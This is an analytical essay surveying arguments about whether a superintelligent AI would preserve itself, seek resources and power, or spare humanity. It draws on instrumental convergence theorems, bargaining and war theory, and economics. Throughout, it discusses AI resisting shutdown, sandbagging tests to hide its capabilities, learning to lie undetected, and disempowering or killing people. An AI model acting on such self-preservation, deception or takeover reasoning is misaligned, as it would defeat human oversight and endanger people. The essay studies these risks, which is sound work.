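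A model's good behaviour can be easy to undo. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws the user had not asked for. When it was then asked a set of unrelated questions, the model gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. This hardly ever happened when the examples contained the same code but the user had requested the flaws for a class on computer security. The retraining changed how the model behaved towards people without making it more intelligent.

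In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees that today's language models are not ruthless but expects a superintelligence to be, unless someone invents better methods. He reasons that an AI that does astonishing things must have some way of finding the right actions, because random ones would fail. He knows of only two ways that work. One is to imitate skilled people, which brings some of their decency too. The other is to search for whatever actions best achieve an objective, which tends to turn mild aims into extreme ones. A machine that searches for ways to make someone happy may settle on drugging them by force. If its makers punish it for lying, it may only learn to lie without getting caught.

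Byrnes thinks that imitation can't produce a superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. To do the same, the AIs would need a way to tell good new ideas from bad ones, and Byrnes believes they would have to judge by results. In his view, what they had learned from people would gradually become a smaller part of what they knew, and the decency they had picked up from people would fade with it. He doubted that language models could make this kind of progress and expected superintelligence to come from another kind of AI. Language models have since made original discoveries, so it now matters more whether they would stay decent as they went further beyond what people know.

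Several commenters challenged Byrnes. One pointed out that humans also learn from results but have social instincts that keep most of them from becoming ruthless, and suggested that a language model might have picked up something similar by imitation and could build on it. Another thought it more than 50% likely that training in good character would keep AI systems nice if developers continued it as the systems learned, though he was more nervous about superintelligence. He argued that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI could do the same. Byrnes replied that learning without human guidance needs some objective to keep it on course, and that pursuing this objective would eventually crowd out the niceness.

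The critics seem right that the AI's niceness need not fade, because developers could make training in good character a fixed share of everything it learns. But someone would have to judge whether its character was still good, which would get harder as the AI began to act for reasons people couldn't follow. This training could also teach the AI only to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes worries.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a problem that would remain even if the training works. Anthropic's model Claude behaves in a fairly human way, but as it became superintelligent it would have to work out how a superintelligent Claude would behave, with no human example to follow. Its guess might differ from what people would want if they became that intelligent. How much this matters depends on how closely an AI's values need to match human ones. Torres compares human values to a phone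 number, since getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted. But most neighbours get along despite larger differences in their values, although none of them has had the power of a superintelligence.

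## Self-preservation, resources and the cost of sparing humanity

A superintelligence could have values quite different from ours and still leave us in peace, if it wanted nothing we need. Pessimists think it would want much of what we need, whatever its goal, though they don't expect it to hate anyone.

### Means that serve almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. Like Müller and Cannon's imaginary Go program, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would also have a reason to break into other people's computers, because more computing power would help it play better. Both aims would follow from its goal of winning at chess, even if nobody had given it those aims.

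This is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. In 2012 he listed several means that serve almost any final goal. Besides survival and resources, they include keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would stop calculating if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. It would calculate faster with more computers, which take metal and electricity to build and run. Because pi has infinitely many digits, the AI could always use more of both. People use the same metal and electricity, and they might try to switch it off.

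Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must try to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it still has. That may be right about rationality, but a machine that judges a change of goal by its present goal, as Häggström expects, would still have a reason to prevent the change.

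### A theorem about shutdown

The chess robot and the pi calculator are only examples, and anyone can invent a goal for which survival is useless. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that such goals are the exception. They modelled an agent that moves among a fixed set of states, such as the positions in a game. The agent collects a state's reward whenever it is there, and it always finds the best route. They then asked what we could predict about the route if we knew how the states were connected but not their rewards.

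Suppose a robot has two buttons. The red button switches it off for good. The green button keeps it running and lets it choose one of three rooms, where it will then stay. We don't know how much reward the robot gets from each of these four outcomes. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties, each is equally likely to be the highest. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4 and staying on with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best 99% of the time.

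The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 10. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also count by rearranging rewards among states. Their main theorem covers agents that care about their average reward over the long run. Roughly, if one choice offers copies of all the final outcomes that another offers, plus others, then for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the other.

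Shutdown is usually a single outcome with nothing after it, so most goals give an AI a reason to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the final screen for ever, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other positions. Most ways of assigning rewards to those positions make staying alive the best choice, even if the rewards have nothing to do with the game's real score.

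Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues also suggest that most reward functions would make a robot avoid breaking a vase, because it couldn't undo the damage. But they conjecture that their results extend to gathering resources at the expense of everyone else, though they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Their results assume that the agent never makes a mistake and can see all of its finite world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that the agent never makes a mistake and covers many other ways of making decisions.

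### Trained goals are not random draws

The probability of 3/4 applies to a robot whose goals we know nothing about. Developers know something about a system's goals, since they choose what to train it to do. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) with an example about himself. He imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If we add the options of blackmailing and murdering her, three of the four acts are crimes, and most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. This is almost no evidence about how likely he is to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

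Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is fairly hopeful that training can get an AI close to the intended goal. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares learning human values with learning human faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs almost never does. She makes an exception for an AI that pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act, since its real goal could be almost anything.

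Thorstad accepts that training often goes somewhat wrong. In one experiment, a program rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he points out that many such failures come from very simple systems. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is reassuring about what the model understands but, like the test scores Thompson cites, doesn't show how a far more capable system would act when it had something to gain.

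Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with a sealed region called Dreamland, where the agent can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. Suppose the red button in the two-button case leads to nine ways of counting sheep instead of a single shutdown. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting the red button is best with probability 3/4. This would imply that we could make a superintelligence safe just by giving it more harmless options in Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would treat all nine outcomes as much the same. The number of outcomes is therefore not a good guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown relied on that number.

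In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has random desires, and still reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom did. Sia would tend to keep her desires, to leave less to chance, and to prefer choices that leave her more options later. For example, suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and the offers stop when she takes one. If she is equally likely to want any of them most, there is a 9 in 10 chance that she will let the first one go.

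This is not the same as wanting to survive. Gallow also imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. A Sia with random desires would probably play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing. The risk of death doesn't deter her, since random desires are as likely to favour her death as her survival.

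Gallow's point about random desires is fair, but few people would build an AI with such desires. Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much Sia values one outcome from how much she values another. But a machine that wants paperclips values a world with a million of them almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one. If an AI wants to achieve something in the world and expects to be good at it, it has a reason to keep itself running.

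In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a better argument for expecting a machine to preserve itself, one that does not depend on counting outcomes. A machine that no longer exists has no choices left. If it survives, it can get roughly the same result by doing nothing, and it may be able to get a better one. Survival therefore rarely leaves it worse off, unless it cares whether it exists or has to give something up to survive.

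### Wanting some resources and wanting all of them

A thing can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he doesn't want to spend his life on it. Thorstad would also find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that to show a superintelligence would be a catastrophe, one has to show that it would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded, leaving people unable to shape their own future. The power-seeking theorem doesn't show this, because it is about agents putting themselves in a better position to reach their goals, which might be goals such as saving the whales.

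Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that whatever it gave up to do so would no longer matter. Gallow answers that a loss is whatever the agent would rather not give up, so we can't know that the loss would be small without knowing what the agent wants. An AI that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to conquer anything first, because that would delay the milk.

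An AI could want power without wanting it above everything else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which generally seek power but don't try to wipe out every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. But countries also fear each other's armies, so the comparison is less reassuring for an AI that no one can match in power.

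Grace notes that an AI's goal may be easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, in which case it gives the AI no reason to take over the universe. She also doubts that AI systems must pursue any goal as far as possible to be useful. A system could make Walmart more profitable by planning and forecasting, as a good manager does, without looking for new ways to control customers' brains. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. But employers also pay for initiative, and they may not get much of it without some of the persistence that worries pessimists.

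Even a limited goal can become unlimited if the AI has to be certain that it has achieved it. Bostrom has given the example of an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it might go on building better instruments to check its count, because there is always some small chance of a mistake. Developers could avoid this by designing the AI to stop once it is almost sure, if they can control its goals that precisely.

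Tarsney takes a position between Bostrom and the critics. He shows that a larger set of possibilities is never worse for an agent and is sometimes better, so power has some general appeal. But which of two choices gives more power often depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first choice lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should make the first choice, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome, while the second choice would give it only a 92% chance of doing so. An agent that likes only one outcome should make the second choice, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%.

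These differences stop mattering when absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can get whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less so for systems in a world of many rivals, where seizing power is risky. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else would belong to the more dangerous group. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be enough to worry about.

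One agent can have power without making another worse off. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so polite that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. People and a superintelligence would be in a worse position if they wanted to use the same resources for different things. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy them both, but they are likely to quarrel if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

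### How little sunlight Earth needs

Optimists answer that there is plenty of energy for both humans and a superintelligence. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. Earth catches only about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of this, less than five parts in ten billion, but even that is more than 8,000 times as much energy as people use. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy.

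Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* that being able to spare something is not a reason to give it away. He compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he put at $170 billion. That fraction is about $77. Arnault would never miss it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that places no value on people would gain a little by taking Earth's sunlight too, and would lose nothing it values.

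This is correct, but Yudkowsky's argument is explicitly about superintelligences that "don't care about you". Arnault would surely pay $77 to keep eight billion people alive, and so would almost anyone else. If a superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it would be more likely to spare us because doing so would take so few of its resources.

How little a machine could care about people and still spare them depends on how it values everything else. Suppose it wants paperclips but also has some concern for people. If each extra paperclip matters less to it the more it has, then at some point it will value human lives more than the paperclips it could make with the last few ten-billionths of the Sun's light. But suppose every paperclip matters as much as the one before. Earth has enough mass for about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> one-gram paperclips, or roughly 700 million billion for every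 person alive, so a machine that valued each human life as much as a trillion paperclips would still want to take the planet apart.

A superintelligence that cared slightly about humans might move everyone into space before using up the Earth. If it would give up a trillion paperclips, which weigh a million tonnes, to save one person, then it should be willing to do this, because it could probably keep a person alive in space with far less material. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes and houses seven people, although it needs supplies from Earth.

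A model trained on human writing seems more likely to care slightly about humans than a machine programmed to count paperclips, but it might care about the wrong thing. A machine that cared about human culture might be satisfied with copies of our books, and one that cared about human happiness might prefer to replace us with happier people. Slight concern would protect us only if the machine cared that people alive now stay alive, and if nothing else it wanted outweighed that.

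### Why people would be in the way early on

The calculation about sunlight applies to a machine that already controls the Sun's output. Every superintelligence would start with much less. It would run in data centres on Earth, using land and electricity that people could use for other things. Farming alone takes up almost half of the world's habitable land. At this stage, sparing people would mean giving up a large share of the resources within its reach.

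The rest of the solar system has far more resources than Earth. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. Kornetzke's hope that an AI would leave Earth for richer supplies elsewhere is therefore reasonable in the long run. But the AI would first need mines, factories and rockets to get there, and the materials for those are on Earth.

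Waste heat could be a problem even if the machines took little land. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and sends the same amount back into space. If machines released another tenth of that as heat, for example from fusion reactors, the planet would have to warm by roughly 6 or 7°C to get rid of it. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour could make the warming worse. A tenth of the absorbed sunlight is about 600 times the energy people use today. At 2% growth a year, energy use would take more than three centuries to rise that far. If machines built more machines and doubled their energy use every year, it would take a little over nine years. They could avoid heating the planet by moving their industry into space, but that would slow them down, and a machine that doesn't care about the climate has no reason to accept the delay.

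People could also fight back by cutting the power, bombing the data centres or building another superintelligence with different goals, which might be the greatest threat to the first. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares asks in *But why would the AI kill us?* why a machine would leave "clever antagonists at your rear". The risk of resistance gives a machine a reason to act against people even if it has no use for their land or atoms.

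The need for security is a stronger reason for an AI to disempower people than to exterminate them. At first, it would need people to run the power stations, make its chips and repair its computers, so killing them would be suicidal. Later, it might be able to make people harmless without killing them, by taking over the chip factories and the weapons. An AI that could defeat humanity could probably do this too, though killing people might be quicker or more certain.

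Estimates of how many people a takeover would kill differ accordingly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. One person who replied to Soares thought billions of deaths reasonably likely, but put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's explicitly speculative *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a large fraction of people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but considers literal extinction unlikely. All such figures are guesses, but even a takeover that stopped well short of extinction could be the worst disaster in history.

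### Curiosity and the fear of being judged

Curiosity about humans might not be enough to make a superintelligence keep us. Some people hope it would be, because humans are the only species known to have developed science, and a machine studying other civilisations would have no other known example. But curiosity would protect us only while the machine had more to learn, and it might learn most of what it wanted from recordings, brain scans and a small captive population. Scientific interest has also sometimes harmed the animals involved. In 1844 fishermen killed the last known pair of great auks, on an island off Iceland, because collectors would pay for specimens.

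A superintelligence might also spare people out of caution, because it could not be certain that it was the most powerful thing in existence. It might one day meet aliens who judged it by how it had treated us, or it might be living in a simulation that somebody had set up to test it. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that such a judge exists and would destroy it for killing humanity. If it killed us to take Earth's sunlight, it would gain less than half a billionth of what it already had, and its expected loss would be a millionth, more than 2,000 times as much.

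But the machine could also imagine a judge who would punish it for wasting sunlight on us, so it would need some reason to think the merciful judge more likely. There may be one, since creatures that live in societies generally need rules against killing, and whoever runs a simulation might well have descended from such creatures. But a superintelligence would know much more about this than we do, and it might conclude that nobody is watching. The bet also looks good only while the machine gives up almost nothing by sparing people. If leaving people alone gave them a 1% chance of switching the machine off, the danger from us would be 10,000 times the danger from the judge.

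### When conflict is most likely

Conflict is most likely when a machine's goal gives no weight to people and can always be advanced with more resources. Calculating digits of pi is one such goal, and maximising a company's profits could be another if the machine pursued it without limit. A goal that the machine can finish soon with few resources is much safer. The machine might still resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it finished, but it would have no reason to resist afterwards.

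Whether an AI would spare humanity depends as much on its stage of growth as on its goal. An AI that still depends on people for electricity and repairs has good reason to keep them alive, and one that gets nearly all its energy and materials from space would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. The most dangerous period is in between, when the AI can run its own power stations and factories but people can still threaten it and most of what it can reach is on Earth. Nobody knows whether that period would last months or decades. Even a superintelligence with some concern for people might decide during that time that sparing them was too great a risk.

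## When a stronger party gains from keeping the peace

A superintelligence that placed no value on people might still leave them alone if it would lose more than it gained by attacking them. Merchants who distrust each other trade every day, and most countries with conflicting aims are not at war. If similar incentives would restrain a machine, people could live alongside it without first giving it good values.

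### The Golden Rule between unequal players

fchaubard thinks that agents who deal with each other for long enough will discover that cooperation serves them best, and that the bigger danger is an AI too unintelligent to discover it. Repeated games like the prisoner's dilemma at Warwick give this some support, since a player who cheats can lose more in later rounds than the cheating gains. But that works only if the cheated partner is still around to stop cooperating.

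Suppose that one player can permanently remove the other. The player loses 30 points by doing so, but then earns 60 points a round by using both players' resources, compared with 48 by cooperating. Over four rounds, the player would earn 210 points by removing the other and 192 by cooperating. Over two rounds, it would earn 90 by removing the other and 96 by cooperating. A long future makes cooperation worthwhile between equals, but here it makes removal worthwhile because the player has more rounds in which to recover the 30 points. A patient superintelligence would therefore have a reason to keep people around only if it gained more with them than it could by using their resources itself.

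Retaliation also requires the two sides to be alike in some ways. In a tit-for-tat strategy, each side copies the other's last move. The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that people might have no equivalent way to retaliate against an AI. If it attacked human civilians, for example, it might have no civilians of its own for people to threaten in return.

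Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, hope for a deeper kind of cooperation called a Berge equilibrium, in which each side chooses what is best for the other. This requires each side to know what the other wants, believe that the other is trying to provide it, and be able to detect and penalise betrayal. They say that AI development currently meets none of these conditions, and they accept that people could not enforce any equilibrium on an AI that surpassed them. They therefore propose raising AI systems somewhat as parents raise children, so that the systems develop moral norms of their own. That may be a good idea, but it relies on the AI's values rather than its incentives.

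### Why wars happen although they are costly

Bargaining theory gives optimists a better argument, because it applies even to enemies. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. If the two sides agree about the odds and can divide the prize, such a split exists whenever war would destroy part of it.

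The split may still be very bad for the weaker side. If an AI had a 95% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 76% of the prize from fighting, and people could expect 4%. A deal that left people with 5% would be better than war for both.

Fearon argued that rational leaders fail to find such deals for two main reasons. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and can gain by bluffing. Suppose people believe they have an 80% chance of winning and the AI believes it has a 70% chance. People will insist on at least 0.64 of the prize and the AI on at least 0.56, which add up to more than the whole. Talking may not help, because a bluffing side would make the same claims as an honest one.

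The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as the throne of Spain, but found this explanation less convincing because rivals can usually compensate each other. The political scientist Powell (2006) argued that such disputes are also commitment problems. The rivals could draw lots for the throne instead of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

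Greater intelligence would not necessarily remove either obstacle. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill from being good at other things, and cites humanity's wars as evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives, so more capable AI may not solve the problem by default. For example, even highly skilled bargainers can have reason to hide information from each other.

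Goldstein expects private information to be an unusually serious problem between people and AI. Scores on AI tests can't be converted into odds of winning a war, and nobody has fought a war of this kind. Biological weapons would be useless against computers, and people might be slow to understand which weapons worked. Officials who regard AI as a mere tool might put their chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to negotiate.

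The AI might also hide its strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case where people are ready to halt any AI they know to be highly capable. As long as an AI loses little by hiding its capabilities and tests seldom expose it, every highly capable AI that wants to keep running gains by deliberately doing badly on the tests, including one with good values. People would then learn little from the tests, and they could not treat concealment as proof of bad intentions.

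### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides with perfect information can still go to war if one is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as control of the world's computers in this decade and the next. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps the prize in both. People would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.05 chance in the second. Fighting in either period would reduce people's payoff by 0.2 and the AI's by 0.1.

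Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4 to people. If they keep the peace instead, the most the AI can offer them in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the AI could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from fighting, so it would reject any smaller share, which leaves at most 0.15 for people. The best peace they can count on is therefore worth 1 + 0.15 = 1.15, less than the 1.4 they expect from attacking, so they do better by attacking.

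| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| The best peace people can count on | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Peace with a binding promise of 0.55 for people in the second period | 1.55 | 0.45 |

Both sides would prefer the binding promise to war. The AI would be willing to make it now, but people can foresee that it would gain by breaking it in the second period. Fearon stressed that such a war results from the inability to commit, not from the growth in power alone. If the stronger side could commit itself, it could offer the weaker one enough to prevent war.

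People would keep the peace if they expected their chance of winning later to be at least 0.3 instead of 0.05, provided that the AI then made the largest concession it could accept. They would also keep it if their chance of winning now had already fallen below about two in three, but they would then have to take whatever the AI offered them later. People are most tempted to attack when they still expect to win but think they will soon be unable to.

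The example treats humanity as one player that sees the shift coming. Real governments and companies disagree about how fast AI is improving, and many of them profit from it, so they might not decide anything before the shift happens. That would avoid a war, but it would leave people with the second-period terms.

Goldstein expects a large shift in power because AI systems improve as developers spend more on computing and data, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The AI might also foresee an attack and strike first.

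Some of the issues the two sides would bargain over would shift the balance of power between them. Accepting an off-switch would make the AI weaker, for example, while winning the right to improve itself would make it stronger. Any compromise on these issues would change what each side could demand in the next negotiation.

Goldstein thinks a war would be hard to limit if it did start. Armies often stop at obvious lines, such as a coast or the ban on poison gas, because each expects the other to stop there too. An AI might have no territory or cities, and its data centres might be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, and limiting how fast their capabilities grow. In the example, a limit that kept people's later chance of winning at 0.3 could prevent the war. But somebody would have to enforce the limit, and an AI seeking greater capabilities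 would have a reason to evade it.

Mossakowski and Grass describe a more drastic answer from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. He argues that people and an AI could end up at war even if both meant well, because for a time each could destroy the other. If people thought it likely enough that the AI was cooperative, their best move might be to surrender first. Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic, since people could show over many encounters that they are willing to cooperate. Surrender also makes sense only if the AI's values would lead it to treat people well once it no longer had to.

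Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He says the model does not apply to people stepping on anthills, because fighting a much weaker opponent costs almost nothing. In the two-period example, the largest share people can get in the second period is their chance of winning a war plus the AI's cost of fighting it. For a superintelligence far more powerful than everyone else, both numbers could be close to zero. A peaceful deal would still exist, but the AI would have almost no reason to offer more than a tiny share.

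### Property and contract rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the incentives before that point by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often pursue goals that the rest of us don't share.

Under current law, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain any system whose goals they dislike. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to resist, and the state has a reason to help the company overcome that resistance. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. "Attack" means permanently preventing the other side from pursuing its goals, which includes people switching the AI off.

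| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not change this, because it already expects people to switch it off. A peace treaty would not change it either, because if one side broke the treaty and won, nobody would be left who could sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

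Both sides can gain from a contract. For example, people might give an AI some computing time for its own projects in return for a cure for a type of cancer. If either side broke a contract this small, both would survive and a court could settle the dispute. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of such deals to make peace more valuable than conquest.

In the table, each side gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from a surprise attack, so trade would have to add more than 2,000 to peace to make attacking a peaceful partner a losing choice. If trade added 4,000, each side would get 7,000 from peace. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. The game would then be a stag hunt, and each side should keep the peace only if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the other would. Rights could therefore make peace possible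 without guaranteeing it.

Property would also give an AI something to lose, so courts could fine it and people could impose enforceable duties on it. But an AI with property could buy data centres and hire people, which might bring forward the shift in power that makes war tempting. It could also legally outbid people for land and electricity.

The proposal targets AI of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that much stronger systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking us. But they add that human work could stay valuable for a long time, even to some superintelligent systems. If so, trade could keep the peace well after AI had overtaken us. Otherwise, the rights would help only for a while, and people would have helped the AI grow rich in the meantime.

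### Why a strong machine might tax people instead of robbing them

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about superintelligence. (He is not the Alan Thompson who expects intelligence to bring kindness.) He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own, so it must choose between buying the zinc and stealing it. Thompson removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time and asks what the machine would do.

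At first, people can still punish the machine. It gains most by stealing unpunished, less by trading, and least by stealing and being punished. It will trade if it expects punishment, but people will punish it only if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft. So a threat to shut down the whole internet over a few stolen tonnes of zinc would not be believable.

Next, the machine becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. People cannot resist it, but they can move much of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. If the machine takes everything this year, it will have less to take next year. It may do better by taking only part of the zinc each year, so that people have enough reason to stay.

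Whether it does so depends on its patience. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after people have left, and T what it gets each year by skimming. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, it will skim when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that taking everything yields 10 units in the first year and 2 in every later year, while skimming yields 6 every year. The machine skims if its discount factor δ is at least one half.

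In the third case, there are no rivals and nobody can leave, but the same formula applies for a different reason. People who lose everything have little incentive to produce more, so the machine takes part of their output as a tax and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a bandit who settles in one place may start to behave like a king. People are worse off than they would be with trade, but they survive. Thompson accepts that the machine might enslave them, but he expects it to feed its slaves and treat their illnesses if that raised their output.

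In the last case, the machine gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect future production. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the machine wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. Thompson calls this trading on credit, an idea he takes from research on traders and bandits in nineteenth-century Africa.

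The table puts invented numbers on the machine's payoffs, in the order that Thompson gives them.

| People's position | The machine's payoffs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Unpunished theft 10, trade 5, punished theft −5 | Trades, if punishment is worth its cost to people |
| They can move to a rival | Theft 10 and then 2 a year, skimming 6 a year, trade 1 a year | Skims, if δ is at least 0.5 |
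| They cannot leave | Theft 10 and then 2 a year, tax 6 a year, trade 1 a year | Taxes, if δ is at least 0.5 |
| They face a single grab and can hold back production | Theft of a large stock 10, trade 6, ignoring people 3, theft of a small stock 1 | Pays in advance, if zinc on delivery is worth at least half as much to it as zinc now |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot impose credible penalties, they have nowhere else to go, and the machine is short-sighted. He thinks a machine with no natural lifespan would probably be patient. He warns against deliberately building short-sighted AI because, in his model, a powerful machine that disregards the future takes everything immediately. Some researchers favour short-sighted AI because it might be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown.

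Trading on credit is the weakest of these protections. It assumes that the machine can seize any existing zinc but can't force people to make more. A machine that strong could threaten anyone who produced too little, or take back its payment after the zinc arrived. Thompson also ranks this case as better for people than taxation if the machine is patient enough, which is odd because he describes this scenario as the bleakest. Rivals might collude, as he admits, and they might also fight each other for the territory where people live.

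### Would the machine gain more by replacing people?

Taxing people makes sense only if they produce something that the machine cannot get more easily another way. Thompson assumes that they do, and defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence can make either 20 computer chips or 10 units of zinc, while a person can make either 1 chip or 2 units of zinc. If the machine makes 2 units of zinc itself, it gives up 4 chips. If it buys them from the person for 2 chips, it saves 2 chips, and the person gets 2 chips for an hour's work instead of 1. Both gain from the trade, even though the machine is 20 times as good at making chips and five times as good at making zinc.

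But the calculation assumes that both sides keep the resources they started with. The person uses land, energy, equipment and food. Suppose the machine could use those resources to run a copy of itself that makes 10 units of zinc an hour. By trading, it gets only 2 units an hour and has to pay for them, so it would gain at least 8 more by taking the resources. Comparative advantage shows how two parties can best use what they have, but not whether the stronger one gains by letting the weaker one keep its resources.

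This can reverse Thompson's conclusion about patience. Suppose the machine collects 6 units of zinc a year by taxing people, but could use 20 units once to replace them with robots and then get 9 units a year. If it values next year's zinc at half of this year's, taxing is worth 12 units and replacing people is worth −2. If it values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's, taxing is worth 60 and replacing people is worth 70, so the more patient machine gets rid of them.

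Thompson argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its intelligence than making zinc, such as designing spacecraft. It could build simpler machines to run the mine, though, even if it had good reason not to do so itself. Noah Smith, an economics writer, has made a more careful case that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. He assumes that the supply of AI is limited, so AI is always busy with something more valuable. According to Mohseni, Smith recognises an exception: if energy can be turned into more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

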